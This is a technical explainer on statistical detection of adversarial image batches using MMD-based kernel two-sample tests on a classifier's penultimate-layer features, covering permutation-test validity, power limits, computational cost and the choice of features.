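# Detecting batches of adversarial images with kernel two-sample tests on a classifier's penultimate-layer features

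## What a batch test decides

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Attackers can make it fail by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, producing what is called an adversarial example. A two-sample test checks statistically whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. To detect adversarial examples, it compares a whole batch of incoming images with a set of trusted clean ones and raises an alarm when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Kernel tests make this comparison with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Since 2021, the leading kernel tests have applied the kernel to the numbers a classifier computes just before its final layer, instead of to pixels.

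### The classifier and its penultimate layer

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute their answer in layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes a typical layer as one that multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix, adds a vector, and replaces negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier predicts the category with the highest probability. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors until the predictions match the known labels of a large collection of images.

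Penultimate-layer features are the vector of numbers that enters the last layer. The last layer can only take weighted sums of these numbers, so the earlier layers must already have encoded the picture in a form that lets weighted sums separate the categories. The vector is usually much shorter than the picture. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, analysed a ResNet-18 classifier, a common design, whose penultimate layer reduces those 3,072 numbers to 64. Papers on batch tests often call this vector "semantic features", following Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*.

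### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

Let f be the classifier and x a clean image. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche et al., 2021) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x) and the distance between x′ and x is below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

Most studies of batch tests measure the distance by the largest change to any pixel value, known as the L∞ norm. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on the original scale. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can change at once. Gao and colleagues tested budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, while Zhou and colleagues went from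 8/255 down to 1/255, which leaves a test much less to detect.

A budget ε is meaningful only together with its norm, so the budgets in two reported results are comparable only if both use the same norm. Some experiments cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm), which allows far less change than capping each value separately at the same ε. An L2 budget of 64/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by little more than 1/255.

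Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the classifier's error. In a black-box attack the attacker sees only what goes in and what comes out. Six attacks recur in the experiments:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error.
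- **BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats that move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point within the budget.
- **Carlini-Wagner**, or CW, solves an optimisation problem that weighs the size of the change against a term that shrinks as the logit of a chosen wrong category overtakes the rest.
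- **AutoAttack** combines four attacks, three of them white-box and one black-box.
- **Square** is the black-box attack within AutoAttack, and researchers also run it alone. It tries random changes and uses the classifier's output scores to decide which to keep.

How well a detector appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that examines images one at a time, using a network's inner layers. It caught 99% of the adversarial examples produced by FGSM and another simple attack. Against the CW attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

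### The task, stated formally

The tester has a reference set X of n clean images drawn from a distribution P, and receives a query batch Y of m images drawn from an unknown distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning the batch comes from the same distribution as the clean images. The alternative is that P ≠ Q.

A batch need not be wholly adversarial. If a share η of the incoming images is adversarial, and A is the distribution of adversarial examples, then

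Q = (1 − η)P + ηA, and so Q − P = η(A − P).

The null hypothesis is true when η = 0. It is false for any larger η, provided that A differs from P, but the gap between the batch's distribution and the clean distribution shrinks in proportion to η. The gap is ten times smaller when one example in ten is adversarial than when all of them are.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues by contradiction that A differs from P. A classifier does well on images distributed like its training data. If the adversarial examples of a category followed that distribution too, the classifier would label them correctly, and they would not be adversarial. The argument is persuasive, but it applies to each category separately. The tester sees a mixed batch without true labels, in which differences within categories could in principle cancel. The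 argument also gives no lower bound on the size of the difference, so only experiments can show whether a batch of practical size is large enough to detect it.

The tester computes a statistic T(X, Y), a number that grows as the two samples diverge, and rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold t. Two probabilities describe how well the test works.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when the batch is wholly clean. Statisticians call such a rejection a Type I error. The tester fixes the highest acceptable rate in advance, and this is the level α, usually 0.05. The threshold then has to satisfy

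Pr(T(X, Y) > t, given P = Q) ≤ α.

Detection power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the batch contains adversarial examples. A power of 0.80 means that the test flags, on average, four in five such batches.

A valid procedure can hold the false-alarm rate at α without any knowledge of what attackers might do, because that rate concerns only clean images. Power depends on the attack, its budget, the adversarial share and both sample sizes, so a tester facing an unknown attack can only estimate it from experiments on known ones. The theoretical guarantee for power, called consistency, is weaker. It means that power approaches 1 as both samples grow if the distributions differ in the property that the statistic measures, but it doesn't determine the power for a batch of 50.

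A reported power figure can also only be interpreted alongside the false-alarm rate, measured on clean batches with the same set-up. As Gao and colleagues point out, a test that rejects every batch catches every attack and is useless. They dropped two candidate tests from their comparison because both had a milder form of this fault, flagging clean batches far more often than the intended 5%.

### What an alarm means

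A rejection supports only the conclusion that the batch does not look like a fresh sample from the source of the reference set. Grosse and colleagues compare the result to that of an intrusion detection system, because the defender learns that something malicious may be going on but not which inputs the attacker manipulated.

The test checks, in the words of Zhou and colleagues, "distributional equality rather than adversariality", so a rejection does not show that there was an attacker. A new camera or a different mix of subjects can make Q differ from P just as an attack can. An unrepresentative reference set can also lead the test to reject a batch of ordinary images.

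Even with a perfect reference set, where α is the chance that a clean batch raises an alarm, the chance that a given alarm is false can be much higher. Suppose that one batch in a hundred contains adversarial examples, that the test has a power of 0.90 against them, and that α is 0.05. Out of 10,000 batches, 100 contain adversarial examples and about 90 of these raise an alarm. The other 9,900 are clean and raise about 495 alarms. Only about 15% of the alarms are genuine, and the proportion is lower if attacks are rarer.

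When a batch is small, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that it contains no adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues ran a 2021-style test on batches of adversarial examples and found a power of 59% with 20 images per batch and 91% with 100. The test missed about two in five of the 20-image batches.

### Batches and single images

Most detectors judge one image at a time. Some are trained on both clean and adversarial images, and these can do poorly on attacks they weren't trained on. A batch test doesn't require collecting known attacks beforehand or changing the classifier.

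*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which describes a defence that includes a batch test, gives control of the false-alarm rate as the main benefit of working in batches. It also draws on a 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues that a detector judging single inputs can work perfectly only if there is a gap between the inputs produced by the two distributions it has to tell apart. Adversarial examples leave no such gap, so perfect single-image detection is generally difficult.

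A single-image detector can control false alarms too, because its operator can set the score cut-off so that only 5% of held-out clean images exceed it. A batch test also combines evidence across images, so a shift too faint to show in any one image can become clear in the average over fifty.

Testing images in batches also requires fewer decisions, which leaves fewer chances for error. Zhou and colleagues consider 1,000 queries, of which 1% are adversarial. A single-image detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 clean images and at most 10 adversarial ones. In batches of 50, the same queries need only 20 tests, which would raise one false alarm on average if all the images were clean. However, batch tests also have little power to detect an attack when only 1% of queries are adversarial.

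A batch test delays detection and doesn't identify which images are adversarial. The defender has to collect enough images before running it, and the first adversarial examples may do damage in the meantime. *One Stone, Two Birds* notes that its own method becomes unstable when batches are too small. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues present batch tests as a complement to single-image detectors. The batch test flags a suspicious batch, and a single-image detector then searches it for the adversarial images.

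### Proposed uses

One proposal is to monitor a stream of queries. The company that runs a classifier queues recent images and tests each batch as it fills, or tests a sliding window of images. After an alarm, it can slow traffic from the source, switch on defences that need more computation, or send the images to a person. Zhou and colleagues intend the test for the model's owner, because it needs the penultimate-layer features, which an outsider who sees only predicted labels cannot compute. Monitoring favours small batches because waiting for more images delays detection.

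The other proposal is to vet data before anyone relies on it. Gao and colleagues imagine a firm that pays outside annotators for labelled pictures to train a model for a client. A competitor conspires with some of the annotators, who slip in adversarial examples to make the model less accurate. The firm can test each annotator's contribution and keep the annotators whose data look clean. In a second scenario, the client collects test pictures to choose among rival suppliers, and a dishonest supplier plants adversarial examples that its own model has already trained on, so that this model scores best. Zhou and colleagues add the case of large training pipelines, where coordinated tampering could contaminate whole batches of third-party data. Vetting is the easier setting for a test because nobody is waiting for an answer and the batches can run to hundreds or thousands of images.

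Both uses are still proposals. Gao et al. and Zhou et al. ran their experiments on public benchmark datasets with attacks they generated themselves. Neither group used a live query stream or paid annotators.

### From 2017 to 2026

Grosse and colleagues proposed the batch test in February 2017. Their test compared the classifier's inputs directly, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from average kernel similarities. Later that year Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to detect images made with their attack. Gao and colleagues returned to the idea in 2021 with semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), which compares penultimate-layer features and tunes the kernel to the data. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues argued that MMD itself suits the problem poorly. Their test, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), replaces it with two statistics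 that measure how widely the features spread and how they change under small random noise.

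## Computing the statistic and its threshold

To run a kernel two-sample test on a query batch and a reference set, the tester passes every image through the classifier and keeps its penultimate-layer features, scores each pair of images with a kernel, and combines the scores into an estimate of the squared MMD. The tester then shuffles the images between the two groups many times, recomputing the estimate each time, and raises an alarm if the original estimate exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

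### Features and kernel similarities

The classifier, with its weights fixed, turns the n reference images and m query images into n + m feature vectors. The reference images should be ones the classifier did not train on, because a network can respond differently to its training images, and that difference alone could cause a false detection. Zhou and colleagues draw their reference images from the CIFAR-10 test set and the validation set of ImageNet-1K, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

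The usual kernel is the Gaussian. For two feature vectors a and b it gives

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and σ is the bandwidth. Identical vectors score 1, vectors a distance σ apart score 0.37, and vectors 2σ apart score 0.02. Some authors write 2σ² in the denominator, so a bandwidth copied from another paper is only meaningful with its formula. The choice of σ affects power but, if the tester makes it without looking at which image belongs to which group, not the false-alarm rate.

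### From similarities to MMD

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built the statistic that later batch tests adopted. They represent a distribution P by its kernel mean embedding, the function

μ_P(t) = E[k(x, t)], with x drawn from P.

Its value at a point t is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. The embedding is therefore high where P puts much of its probability and low elsewhere. The MMD is the distance between two embeddings:

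MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The norm belongs to a space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which the inner product of k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is simply k(x, y). That property turns the squared distance into three averages that anyone can estimate from samples. The name comes from an equivalent definition: among all functions in this space with norm at most 1, MMD is the largest gap between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q.

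A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for vectors of any dimension. A polynomial kernel of degree two isn't, because it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

The batch test's guarantee applies only to the distribution of penultimate-layer features. If an attack changed the images but left that distribution unchanged, the MMD on those features would be zero, and the test could not detect the attack with any amount of data.

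The unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (nm)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The two within-group sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate upwards. Without those terms, the estimate can fall below zero, even though the squared distance it estimates cannot. A negative value means that, on average, the images resemble the other group slightly more than their own.

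When n = m, some papers, including Gao and colleagues', use a variant that also drops the cross-group pairs with matching positions, such as x₁ with y₁. This variant is unbiased too, but it is slightly noisier, and its value depends on the order of the images. Two correct programs can therefore give slightly different values for the same batch.

### An example with three images a side

Suppose the features are single numbers, X = {0, 0.2, 0.4} and Y = {1.0, 1.2, 1.4}, and σ = 1, so the kernel for two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²).

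Within each group, two pairs are 0.2 apart and score 0.961, and one pair is 0.4 apart and scores 0.852. The average is 0.925. The nine cross-group pairs have distances from 0.6 to 1.4, scores from 0.698 down to 0.141, and an average of 0.386. Therefore

MMD²ᵤ = 0.925 + 0.925 − 2 × 0.386 ≈ 1.08.

Including the self-similarities would give 1.13, and the equal-size variant gives 1.06.

Whether 1.08 is large depends on what random splits of the same points would produce. Six points can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, but swapping the groups doesn't change the statistic, so there are only ten values to compute. The observed split gives the highest, 1.08. The next highest is 0.058, from {0, 0.2, 1.0} against {0.4, 1.2, 1.4}, and the other eight are negative, down to −0.264. For any data, the average over all splits is exactly zero, because shuffling makes cross-group pairs no different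 on average from within-group pairs.

The p-value is the fraction of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Here it is 2/20 = 0.10, because swapping the two groups gives the same statistic. This is the lowest p-value possible with three images per group, so at α = 0.05 the test can never reject the null hypothesis, even when the groups don't overlap. With four images per group, there are 70 splits and the minimum p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, so four is the smallest usable size for two equal groups at this level.

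*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) describes an adjustment that makes the false-alarm rate exactly α by rejecting with a suitable probability when the statistic equals the threshold. In the three-against-three example at α = 0.05, that probability is 1/2. The adjustment is valid, but two people testing the same batch could reach opposite verdicts. It also makes little difference at realistic sizes, because two groups of 50 have about 10²⁹ splits.

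### Why shuffle instead of using a formula

The spread of MMD²ᵤ on clean batches depends on P, the distribution of the classifier's features, which has no known closed form. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds that hold for every P, but these have to allow for the worst case. For a Gaussian kernel with 50 images in each sample and α = 0.05, the test using their better bound rejects only if the squared MMD (with self-similarities included) exceeds about 0.48, out of a maximum of 2.

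The universal bound reduced the test's power in their own experiments. They compared gene-activity measurements from normal and tumour tissue, with 25 samples in each group. The test missed the difference every time with the universal bound, but only 1% of the time with a threshold obtained by resampling the pooled data.

### Why the permutation test keeps its level

For clean batches, the permutation test assumes only that the pooled n + m images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption, but clean images that depend on one another, such as consecutive video frames, may not. Gao and colleagues replace shuffling with the wild bootstrap because they were concerned about dependence among adversarial images.

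The proof that false alarms stay at or below α takes five steps.

1. Pool the images of a clean batch with the reference set and ignore which group each came from. By exchangeability, every way of dividing the pool into n and m images was equally likely to be the division that actually occurred.
2. Compute the statistic for every split. The resulting list of values depends only on the pool, whichever split was the real one.
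3. Mark a split if at most a fraction α of all splits, itself included, have a statistic as large as its own. No more than a fraction α of the splits can carry a mark. To see this, take the marked split with the smallest statistic. Every marked split has a value at least that large, and by the marking rule no more than a fraction α of all splits do.
4. The test raises an alarm exactly when the observed split carries a mark. Since all splits were equally likely, the probability of this is at most α.
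5. The bound holds for every possible pool, so it also holds on average over pools.

The test's level holds for any kernel, features or sample size, even with only 5 images. Ties can only make the test more conservative.

The proof does require the tester to treat the observed split the same way as the shuffled ones. If the tester tunes a kernel to separate the two observed groups and then keeps it for the shuffled groups, the statistic tends to be larger for the observed split, which raises the false alarm rate.

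The choice of permutations also matters. Hemerik and Goeman repeat a warning from Southworth and colleagues (2009) against "balanced" permutations, which put equal numbers from each original group into each new one. These produce too many false alarms, even though they may look like a fairer comparison, because the observed split is as unbalanced as possible and so isn't typical of the set it is compared with. The formal proof requires the permutations to form a group, meaning that reversing a permutation or combining two of them always gives another in the set. The set of all permutations meets this requirement, but the balanced set doesn't. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) identifies the group structure as the key to the whole argument.

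### Random permutations and the p-value

Since nobody can go through 10²⁹ splits, the tester draws R random permutations instead. Let T be the observed statistic and T₁, …, T_R the shuffled ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of Tᵣ that are ≥ T) / (R + 1),

and the test raises an alarm if p ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the observed split as one of the permutations. When the batch is clean, the observed split is a random draw from all the splits of the pool, like the other R. The R + 1 values are therefore exchangeable. If there are no ties, T is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it ranks in the top k with probability k/(R + 1). An alarm requires a rank of at most α(R + 1), so its probability is at most α. This guarantee is exact for any R, although the p-value only estimates the one that all the splits would give.

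Leaving out the 1 breaks the guarantee, because the p-value can then be zero. With R = 20 and α = 0.05, the uncorrected rule raises an alarm when at most one shuffled value reaches T. On clean data that happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the stated rate. With R = 100 the rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. The relative error grows when the tester lowers α to allow for many tests. With R = 100 and α = 0.001, the true rate is 1/101, about ten times the intended one. According to Gao and colleagues, the two 2017 studies compared the observed value with a quantile of the shuffled values alone, which is the uncorrected rule. With many shuffles the difference is negligible.

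The smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so the test can raise an alarm only if α(R + 1) ≥ 1, or

R ≥ 1/α − 1.

That means at least 19 permutations for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. When α(R + 1) is a whole number, the test uses the full allowed false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues use R = 100 at α = 0.05. The threshold is then the fifth-largest shuffled value, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5/101, or 4.95%.

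The test is valid at the minimum R, but its result can vary a lot between runs. If the p-value over all splits is 0.03, the estimate from 100 random permutations has a standard error of about 0.017, so a second run on the same batch could easily reverse the decision. With 999 permutations, the standard error is about 0.005. The shuffles take little compute, so there is little reason to stop at 100 when someone will act on the result.

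### Why a consistent test can fail at m = 50

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD test is consistent against any fixed difference between the feature distributions P and Q. But Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how P and Q differ.

In their example, someone draws 2,500 images from P and defines Q as the uniform distribution over them. Q differs from P, and a large enough sample from Q would reveal the difference because images would repeat. But a batch of 50 from Q has a 61% chance of containing no repeats, and such a batch is indistinguishable from 50 fresh draws from P. The chance of no repeats approaches 100% as the initial collection grows.

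Real attacks don't work this way, but they can also produce differences too small for the test to detect. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD the test can distinguish from zero shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n + m) when the two sample sizes grow in step, so halving it takes four times as many images. Because the difference between the batch's distribution and the clean one is proportional to the adversarial share η, the squared MMD is proportional to η². At a share of 20%, the squared MMD is one twenty-fifth of its value for a fully adversarial batch, while the chance variation stays about the same.

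Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on SAMMD, the 2021 test, by attacking a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD flagged 83% of wholly adversarial batches of 50, but only 29% of batches of 10. When only one image in five was adversarial in batches of 50, it flagged 5.2%, hardly more than the 4.0% it flagged when every image was clean.

A larger reference set improves the test, but with a batch of 50 images, going beyond a few hundred reference images adds little, and only a larger batch helps much. Zhou and colleagues measure the information in the two samples by the effective sample size nm/(n + m), which they use to bound the power of their own statistics, including an MMD computed on covariance matrices. With m = 50, the effective size is 25 for 50 reference images, 33 for 100 and 48 for 1,000, and it can never reach 50.

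### Computing cost

Computing the statistic requires the similarity of every pair of images, so the number of kernel evaluations grows as (n + m)². With 50 images in each sample, there are 4,950 distinct pairs. The tester computes their similarities once and stores them in a matrix. A permutation only changes which entries go into which average, just as the small example used the same 15 scores for all 20 splits. The network doesn't have to run again, and R permutations take about R(n + m)² additions.

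Zhou and colleagues timed seven tests with 50 reference and 50 query images, averaging over 100 trials. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are MMD tests that combine several kernels. VD (variance discrepancy) and PCD (perturbation-based covariance discrepancy) are the two components of USAD, their own test.

| Test | Seconds per test, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per test, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| VD | 0.016 | 0.015 |
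| SAMMD | 0.024 | 0.097 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| MMDAgg | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| PCD | 0.117 | 0.759 |
| USAD | 0.132 | 0.772 |

PCD is slow, which makes USAD slow too, because it makes 200 noisy copies of every image, extracts features from each copy and builds a covariance matrix per image. The group estimates that storing the comparisons among reference images in advance would at least halve the time.

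The times in the table are more useful for ranking the tests than for planning capacity. In a separate measurement on CIFAR-10, with 100 reference and 10 query images, the same group reports an end-to-end time of 0.643 seconds for PCD, more than five times the figure in the table for nearly the same number of images. The most likely explanation is that the shorter time leaves out part of the feature extraction. Even so, every test finishes in under a second, and a monitoring system will usually take longer to fill a batch than to test it.

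Computing time and memory matter more when vetting large datasets. Comparing 10,000 images with 10,000 others requires a matrix of 400 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster estimate that uses each image only once. It takes two images from each group at a time, computes the four similarities that MMD needs, and averages the results over these sets of four. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of images and its memory use stays constant, but it is much noisier. They recommend the full statistic when data are scarce and the faster one when data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

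## Choosing the features to compare

A permutation test can keep its false positive rate at the chosen level with any features, so the choice of features mainly affects the test's power. The first tests on batches compared the classifier's raw inputs.

### Tests on raw inputs

Grosse and colleagues used three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. DREBIN describes 129,013 Android apps by yes-or-no features, which the group reduced to 955. MicroRNA contains five measurements from each of 3,966 blood samples, about a third of them from people with breast cancer.

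The group applied a Gaussian kernel directly to these inputs, set the threshold with 10,000 resamplings, and ran each test 200 times. Besides FGSM, they tried a saliency-map attack, which changes the few inputs that most influence the output. They also tried two attacks on simpler classifiers, the linear support vector machine and the decision tree. The table gives the smallest batch size at which all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis.

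| Dataset | FGSM | Saliency map | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | none up to 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not run | 50 |

Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as they should at α = 0.05. The one clear failure was the decision-tree attack on MNIST, which changed a single pixel on average.

Some of these attacks were easy to detect. FGSM on MNIST had a budget of 0.275, or about 70/255, nearly nine times the largest budget that Zhou and colleagues later used. On DREBIN, where every genuine entry is 0 or 1, FGSM and the support-vector attack produce fractional values. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could spot these without a statistical test.

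Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, CW. The test did not reject with 100 MNIST images or with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the entire CIFAR-10 test set. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification", and Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their paper conceding the weakness. Gao and colleagues later ran the untuned Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-10 pixels against six attacks and reached the same conclusion.

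Carlini and Wagner do not state which images they compared with the 10,000 adversarial examples in their CIFAR-10 result. If they used the unaltered originals, each adversarial example had a nearly identical image in the other group. That makes the two groups look more alike than random splits of the same pool, and could hide a small difference. A reference set used to measure a test's power should exclude the originals of the attacked images.

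### What the failure shows

The attack's changes are tiny compared with the ordinary differences between pictures. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs are nearly 20 apart in Euclidean distance, or almost 400 when squared. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples for an undefended CIFAR-10 network were on average only 0.169 from their originals. If such a change is orthogonal to the difference between two photographs, it adds about 0.03 to their squared distance. Under the same condition, even changing every value by 8/255 adds only about 3. A Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on these distances, so the attack barely changes the kernel's values or the MMD.

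On MNIST, the size of the changes also partly explains the gap between the two 2017 experiments. Carlini and Wagner's changes had an average length of 2.05, while FGSM at 0.275 can produce a change of length 7.7.

Pixel comparisons also respond strongly to harmless changes. Grosse and colleagues measured the MMD between MNIST training images and several other sets of images. It was 0.105 for unaltered test images, 0.14 for the saliency-map attack and 0.60 for FGSM at the large budget, but 1.02 for blurred digits.

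Carlini and Wagner's experiment used pixels and an untuned kernel, so it cannot show which caused the poor result. Gao and colleagues found that tuning the bandwidth raised power considerably even on pixels, so the kernel was part of the problem. Carlini and Wagner did not test features from inside the classifier.

Good results on MNIST pixels can also be misleading. Carlini and Wagner traced a different detector's success on MNIST to the image border, where pixels are almost always zero in clean digits and slightly positive in typical adversarial ones. The detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

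### Evidence for late layers

Gao and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through a ResNet-18 and computed the MMD between the two groups' outputs at five layers. The MMD was larger in later layers than in earlier ones, but the paper is inconsistent about which layer had the largest. The main text says it was the penultimate layer. The figure's caption says the last convolutional block had a larger MMD than the three earlier blocks, and it recommends the penultimate layer because it has fewer dimensions.

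The penultimate layer here is an average-pooling layer. It takes the last block's feature maps, which are grids of values covering the picture, and reduces each one to its average. Pooling cannot add information, so any difference in the pooled features must already exist in the last block's output. But pooling leaves far fewer numbers to compare, which helps when the batch is small.

The layer comparison at best suggests which layer's features give the test the most power. The size of an MMD depends on the bandwidth and the scale of the features, both of which can differ from layer to layer. Power depends on how large the MMD is relative to its chance variation, which the comparison does not measure.

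Gao and colleagues also plotted the penultimate-layer features of ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together where possible. Clean CIFAR-10 images form a separate cluster for each category, but the categories are jumbled in the plots of adversarial images. The group takes this as a sign that the features can be used to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

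The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because each point is coloured by the image's true category. When an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, the cat's point moves towards the dogs but keeps its colour, so a successful attack will mix the colours to some extent. The batch test has no access to true categories and can only use the overall shape of the cloud of points, so it would be more relevant to compare the same plots without colours.

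The ablation, an experiment that swaps out one component at a time, gives the most direct evidence. Gao and colleagues compared three tests on CIFAR-10:

- a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth, applied to pixels
- a kernel on features from a separate network, trained to tell the two samples apart
- SAMMD, whose kernel relies mainly on the classifier's penultimate-layer features.

SAMMD had the highest power of the three tests. All three used the wild bootstrap to set their thresholds, so the threshold method cannot explain the difference. In another run, the group kept a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth and changed only its input, and the penultimate-layer features again worked better than pixels.

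The separately trained features may have performed poorly because the extra network had too little training data. In these experiments it was trained on 500 images of each kind, while the classifier had learned its features from 50,000 labelled photographs.

### Why a changed label means changed features

The final layer computes a logit for each category c as

s_c(φ) = w_c · φ + b_c,

where φ is the vector of penultimate-layer features, w_c is a vector of weights and b_c is a constant. The prediction depends on the image only through φ. If an attack left φ alone, every logit would stay the same and so would the label.

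The same formula gives a minimum distance that the features must move. Suppose the clean image has features φ and label a, and the altered image has features φ′ and label b. At φ the logit of a leads that of b by s_a(φ) − s_b(φ). At φ′ the logit of b is at least as high as that of a. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives

(w_b − w_a) · (φ′ − φ) ≥ s_a(φ) − s_b(φ).

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

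‖φ′ − φ‖ ≥ [s_a(φ) − s_b(φ)] / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean image's features to the boundary between the two categories. If the lead is 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 2, the features must move by at least 3. This bound does not depend on the perturbation budget, so a successful attack within 1/255 has to push the features across the same boundary as one within 8/255. The smaller attack can do this because the earlier layers amplify a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

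Every successful adversarial example has displaced features, but this doesn't necessarily change the distribution of features, which is what a batch test detects. If an attack swapped the features of cat and dog images one for one, the overall distribution would stay the same.

Actual attacks don't achieve such a perfect exchange, but they can still move images into regions dense with clean features. Carlini and Wagner tested a single-image detector that estimates how densely clean training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer's feature space, and flags the image if the density is low. It worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples had higher estimated densities than their originals. A two-sample test has an advantage here because a batch with too many images in dense regions also differs from a clean batch.

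The bound also covers only attacks that succeed. Gao and colleagues attacked images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and Zhou and colleagues tested only adversarial examples that fooled the model. In a live stream, some attacks would fail, and altered images that are still labelled correctly may have features close to those of clean images. Such images would take up places in the batch but add little to the difference between the batch and clean images.

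### Features that raise false alarms

Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of feature that single-image detectors use. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data appear to have around a point, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the centre of a category, giving more weight to directions in which that category normally varies little. The group fed each into a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth, but dropped both tests because they flagged too many clean batches.

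The features' sensitivity to any perturbation, which Gao and colleagues blame for the false alarms, can't fully explain them. Clean batches contain no attacker's perturbation, and natural variation affects the reference images as much as the query images. In a valid permutation test, a very sensitive feature would widen the spread of the shuffled statistics as well as increase the observed statistic. A high false-alarm rate suggests that the procedure treats the two groups differently.

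Both kinds of feature make this mistake easy, because they describe an image relative to other images. If the tester finds every image's nearest neighbours within the reference set, reference images are compared with their own group and query images with a different one, so their LID values can differ even when all the images are clean. If the tester calculates category centres from the reference images, those images will tend to lie closer to the centres than new ones do. Gao and colleagues don't identify which step went wrong in their tests. The tester can avoid both problems by fitting any centres, neighbours or scaling on a third set of clean images, then applying one fixed function to both samples.

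Penultimate-layer features meet this condition when neither sample includes the classifier's training images. Each vector depends on one image and on weights fixed beforehand.

### When the mix of categories differs

A classifier trains its features to separate categories, which makes a test on them very sensitive to the proportion of each category in the batch. A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose that two images of the same category have an average kernel similarity of u, and two images of different categories an average of v. If category c makes up a share p_c of the clean distribution and q_c of the batch's distribution, the formula for the squared MMD reduces to

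MMD² = (u − v) Σ_c (p_c − q_c)².

If ten categories are equally common in the reference distribution, and one doubles to 20% of the traffic while the other nine shrink equally, the sum of squared differences in category proportions is 0.011. If all the traffic comes from one category, the sum is 0.9, which is 81 times as large. A wildlife camera that photographs only deer for an hour could therefore set off the alarm without any attacker.

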